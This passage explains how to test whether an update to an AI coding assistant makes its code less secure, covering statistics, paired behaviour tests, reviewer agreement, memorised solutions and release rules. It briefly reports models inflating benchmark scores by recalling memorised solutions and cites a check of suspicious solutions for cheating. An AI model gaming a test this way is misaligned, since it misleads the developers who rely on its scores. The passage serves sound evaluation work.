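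The results also depend on the programming language. When asked for code that checks signed login tokens, models wrote vulnerable code in 73% of working Go answers and 4% of working Python answers. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signature algorithm, so nearly all Python code specifies it. An evaluator who tested only Python would miss the problem.

Some apparent losses will be due to chance. Testing 31 types of flaw at the 5% significance level produces one or two false alarms on average, and several of CWEval's types have only one or two tasks. An evaluator who sees a possible loss should write new tasks for that flaw and run both models again.

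### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose 40% of the old model's answers are insecure, and the true figure for the new model is 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the evaluator needs this many independent answers from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% takes the same sample size, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample size needed.

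With 100 answers to each of its 119 tasks, CWEval yields 11,900 answers per model, which looks like plenty. But answers to the same task tend to be alike. If a model always joins strings in the customer search, its hundredth answer adds nothing to its first. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same task are unrelated and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With m answers per task:

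effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, ten answers to each of 119 tasks are equivalent to about 216 independent answers. Collecting 100 answers per task instead adds 10,710 answers but raises the equivalent to only about 236. Reaching the equivalent of 1,470 independent answers with ten answers per task would take roughly 810 tasks.

Using the same tasks for both models recovers some precision, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The size of this gain can be roughly estimated from the published results. Between GLM 4.5 and GLM 4.7, the share of working but insecure answers changed by 1.4 points (p = 0.316), which implies that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4 points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which behave less alike, the same calculation gives 11 points. With 11,900 independent answers,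 the test could have detected a change of under 2 points. The GLM figure is probably the better guide, because a model should closely resemble its predecessor after a short round of feedback training.

Endor Labs runs each agent once per task, and its percentages imply 179 scored tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 67 of them securely and GPT-6 Astra solved 61, a difference that could easily be chance. Fable 5.0 solved 35 securely, so the improvement from 5.0 to 5.1 is almost certainly real.

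### Testing warnings, questions, refusals and silence

Feedback is more likely to remove behaviours that developers notice than parameterised queries, so a release test made up only of code would overlook the likeliest losses. The evaluator can write requests in pairs, so that a behaviour is useful in one and unnecessary in the other:

| Behaviour | Request where it is useful | Request where it is unnecessary |
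|---|---|---|
| Warning | Extend a joined query that takes surnames from a public form | Extend a joined query that uses a fixed list of surnames |
| Question | Add a customer search, with no word on who may use it | Add a customer search for signed-in staff only |
| Refusal | Write a program to steal another shop's customer records | Test the developer's own search for SQL injection |
| Offering a repair | Work in a file with an unsafe query | Work in a file where every query is already safe |

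The model has improved if warnings become rarer only in the right-hand column, but if they become rarer in both columns, training has just made it warn less often overall.

The evaluator should count the cases where the assistant could have suggested a secure repair but didn't. Suppose 100 files each contain an unsafe query, and the old model offers a correct repair in 60 of them and the new model in 30. Every suggestion from both models is secure, so both have a security rate of 100%, but the new model leaves 30 more queries unrepaired.

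An agent's preparation is also worth testing. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent's solution worked but was insecure, the agent was less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden security risks. Compagna (2026) gives an example of good preparation in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. Asked to make the error log of Home Assistant, a home automation program, available over the web, Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading before its first edit. It found that the usual way of serving files skipped the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. Feedback that favours quick results could discourage this kind of reading, and the change might be visible in the agent's logs before it affects test scores.

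### Checking live use

Benchmark tasks rarely match what a product's users ask for, so a company can also run an A/B test and have reviewers label a sample of suggestions from both models for security.

The company should break the results down by how sensitive the code is. Suppose 5% of suggestions go into code for logins, payments or customer records. If the share of these that are insecure doubles from 10% to 20%, while the share elsewhere stays at 2%, the overall figure rises only from 2.4% to 2.9%. Reviewers should therefore examine a larger fraction of the sensitive suggestions and weight the results to correct for this when calculating the overall figure.

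Dividing security results by user group is useful for the same reason. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* points out that a team working mainly in Python and a team working in Java may see different security results from the same release. Other useful divisions are between business and personal accounts, new and experienced developers, and projects with and without code review.

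### What the tests can miss

Analysers and experts often disagree about whether code is secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which the analyser CodeQL found the expected flaw in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%. Peng and colleagues use a CodeQL rule for unsafe checks on web addresses to show why this happens. The rule caught two insecure versions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

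Expert reviewers' judgments need checking too. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), two researchers reviewed every program independently and then resolved their disagreements using a written guide. A release test can copy this procedure and also hide which model wrote each program. Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading when flaws are rare. Two reviewers who each mark a random tenth of programs as vulnerable will agree on about 82% of all programs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agreed on 90% of programs instead, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, far below the 1 for perfect agreement.

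Public benchmarks have another weakness, which is that models may have seen the solutions during training. Compagna reports scores with memorised solutions counted and with them removed:

| Model in Claude Code | Working and secure, memorised solutions counted | Working and secure, memorised solutions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

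Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports that recalled solutions had inflated Claude Opus 4.8's first security score in Claude Code, which was 23.5%. The company's leaderboard lists 14.5% with those solutions removed. Removing such solutions also puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5. The problem doesn't affect every model equally, since Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, found no confirmed cheating among 16 suspicious solutions.

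Comparing a model with its earlier version can miss a decline in secure behaviour. Both versions may have memorised the same secure solution, so the test would show no change even if the new version writes less secure code on unfamiliar tasks. The company needs some private test tasks written after the model's training data was collected.

Even good tests cover only known flaws. SusVibes depends on vulnerabilities that developers had found and repaired, sometimes long after the code went into use. A company should keep the old and new models' answers so that it can retest both sets when researchers publish a new kind of attack and learn whether an earlier release made the code less secure.

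### Deciding whether to release

Before it sees the results, the company should decide how large a rise in working but insecure answers it will tolerate. If it allows a rise of 2 percentage points from a starting level of 35%, it needs about 8,900 independent answers per model to have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged model is within that margin. The rules below use this margin and a 95% confidence interval. The margin is an example, and a company whose assistant writes payment software might reasonably choose a smaller one.

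| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the rise lies above 2 points | Block the release |
| The interval includes 2 points | Keep the old model in use and add more tasks |
| The whole interval lies below 2 points | Pass this part of the test |
| Func-sec@1 clearly falls by more than 2 points | Block the release, even if the secure share of working code rises |
| Reviewers confirm a new, serious flaw in answers to a common request | Block the release, even if the average has improved |
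| One type of flaw looks worse on one or two tasks | Write more tasks for that flaw |
| The model has become secure only when reminded | Block the release, unless the product always includes the reminder |
| Useful warnings become rarer | Find out whether the model now repairs the code instead |

A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to pass, because a small test will usually give that result. Critical weaknesses also need to be counted separately. When Kharma and colleagues trained 12 developers to ask an assistant for secure code, the total number of weaknesses fell by 31.5%, while critical ones fell by 79%, from 24 to 5. A model could also end up with fewer weaknesses overall but more critical ones.

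Automatic tests cost less than expert review. Fable 5.1's full run cost $672 in computing, while Haynes estimates that expert review of its 156 working patches, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800. A company can run the automatic tests often and save expert review for sensitive code, disputed verdicts and a random sample of answers that passed.

Frequent updates need one more safeguard, because increases in insecure code too small to detect in a single update can add up. Suppose each update raises the insecure share by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that increase from a starting level of 35% would take about 14 million independent answers per model, so every update would pass a comparison with the one before. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, the insecure share would have risen by 5 points. The company should therefore keep one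 model as a fixed reference for months, compare each update with it on a small set of tasks, and run the full test about once a week. If the insecure share has risen above the reference model's by more than the margin, the company can return to the last version that passed the full test.
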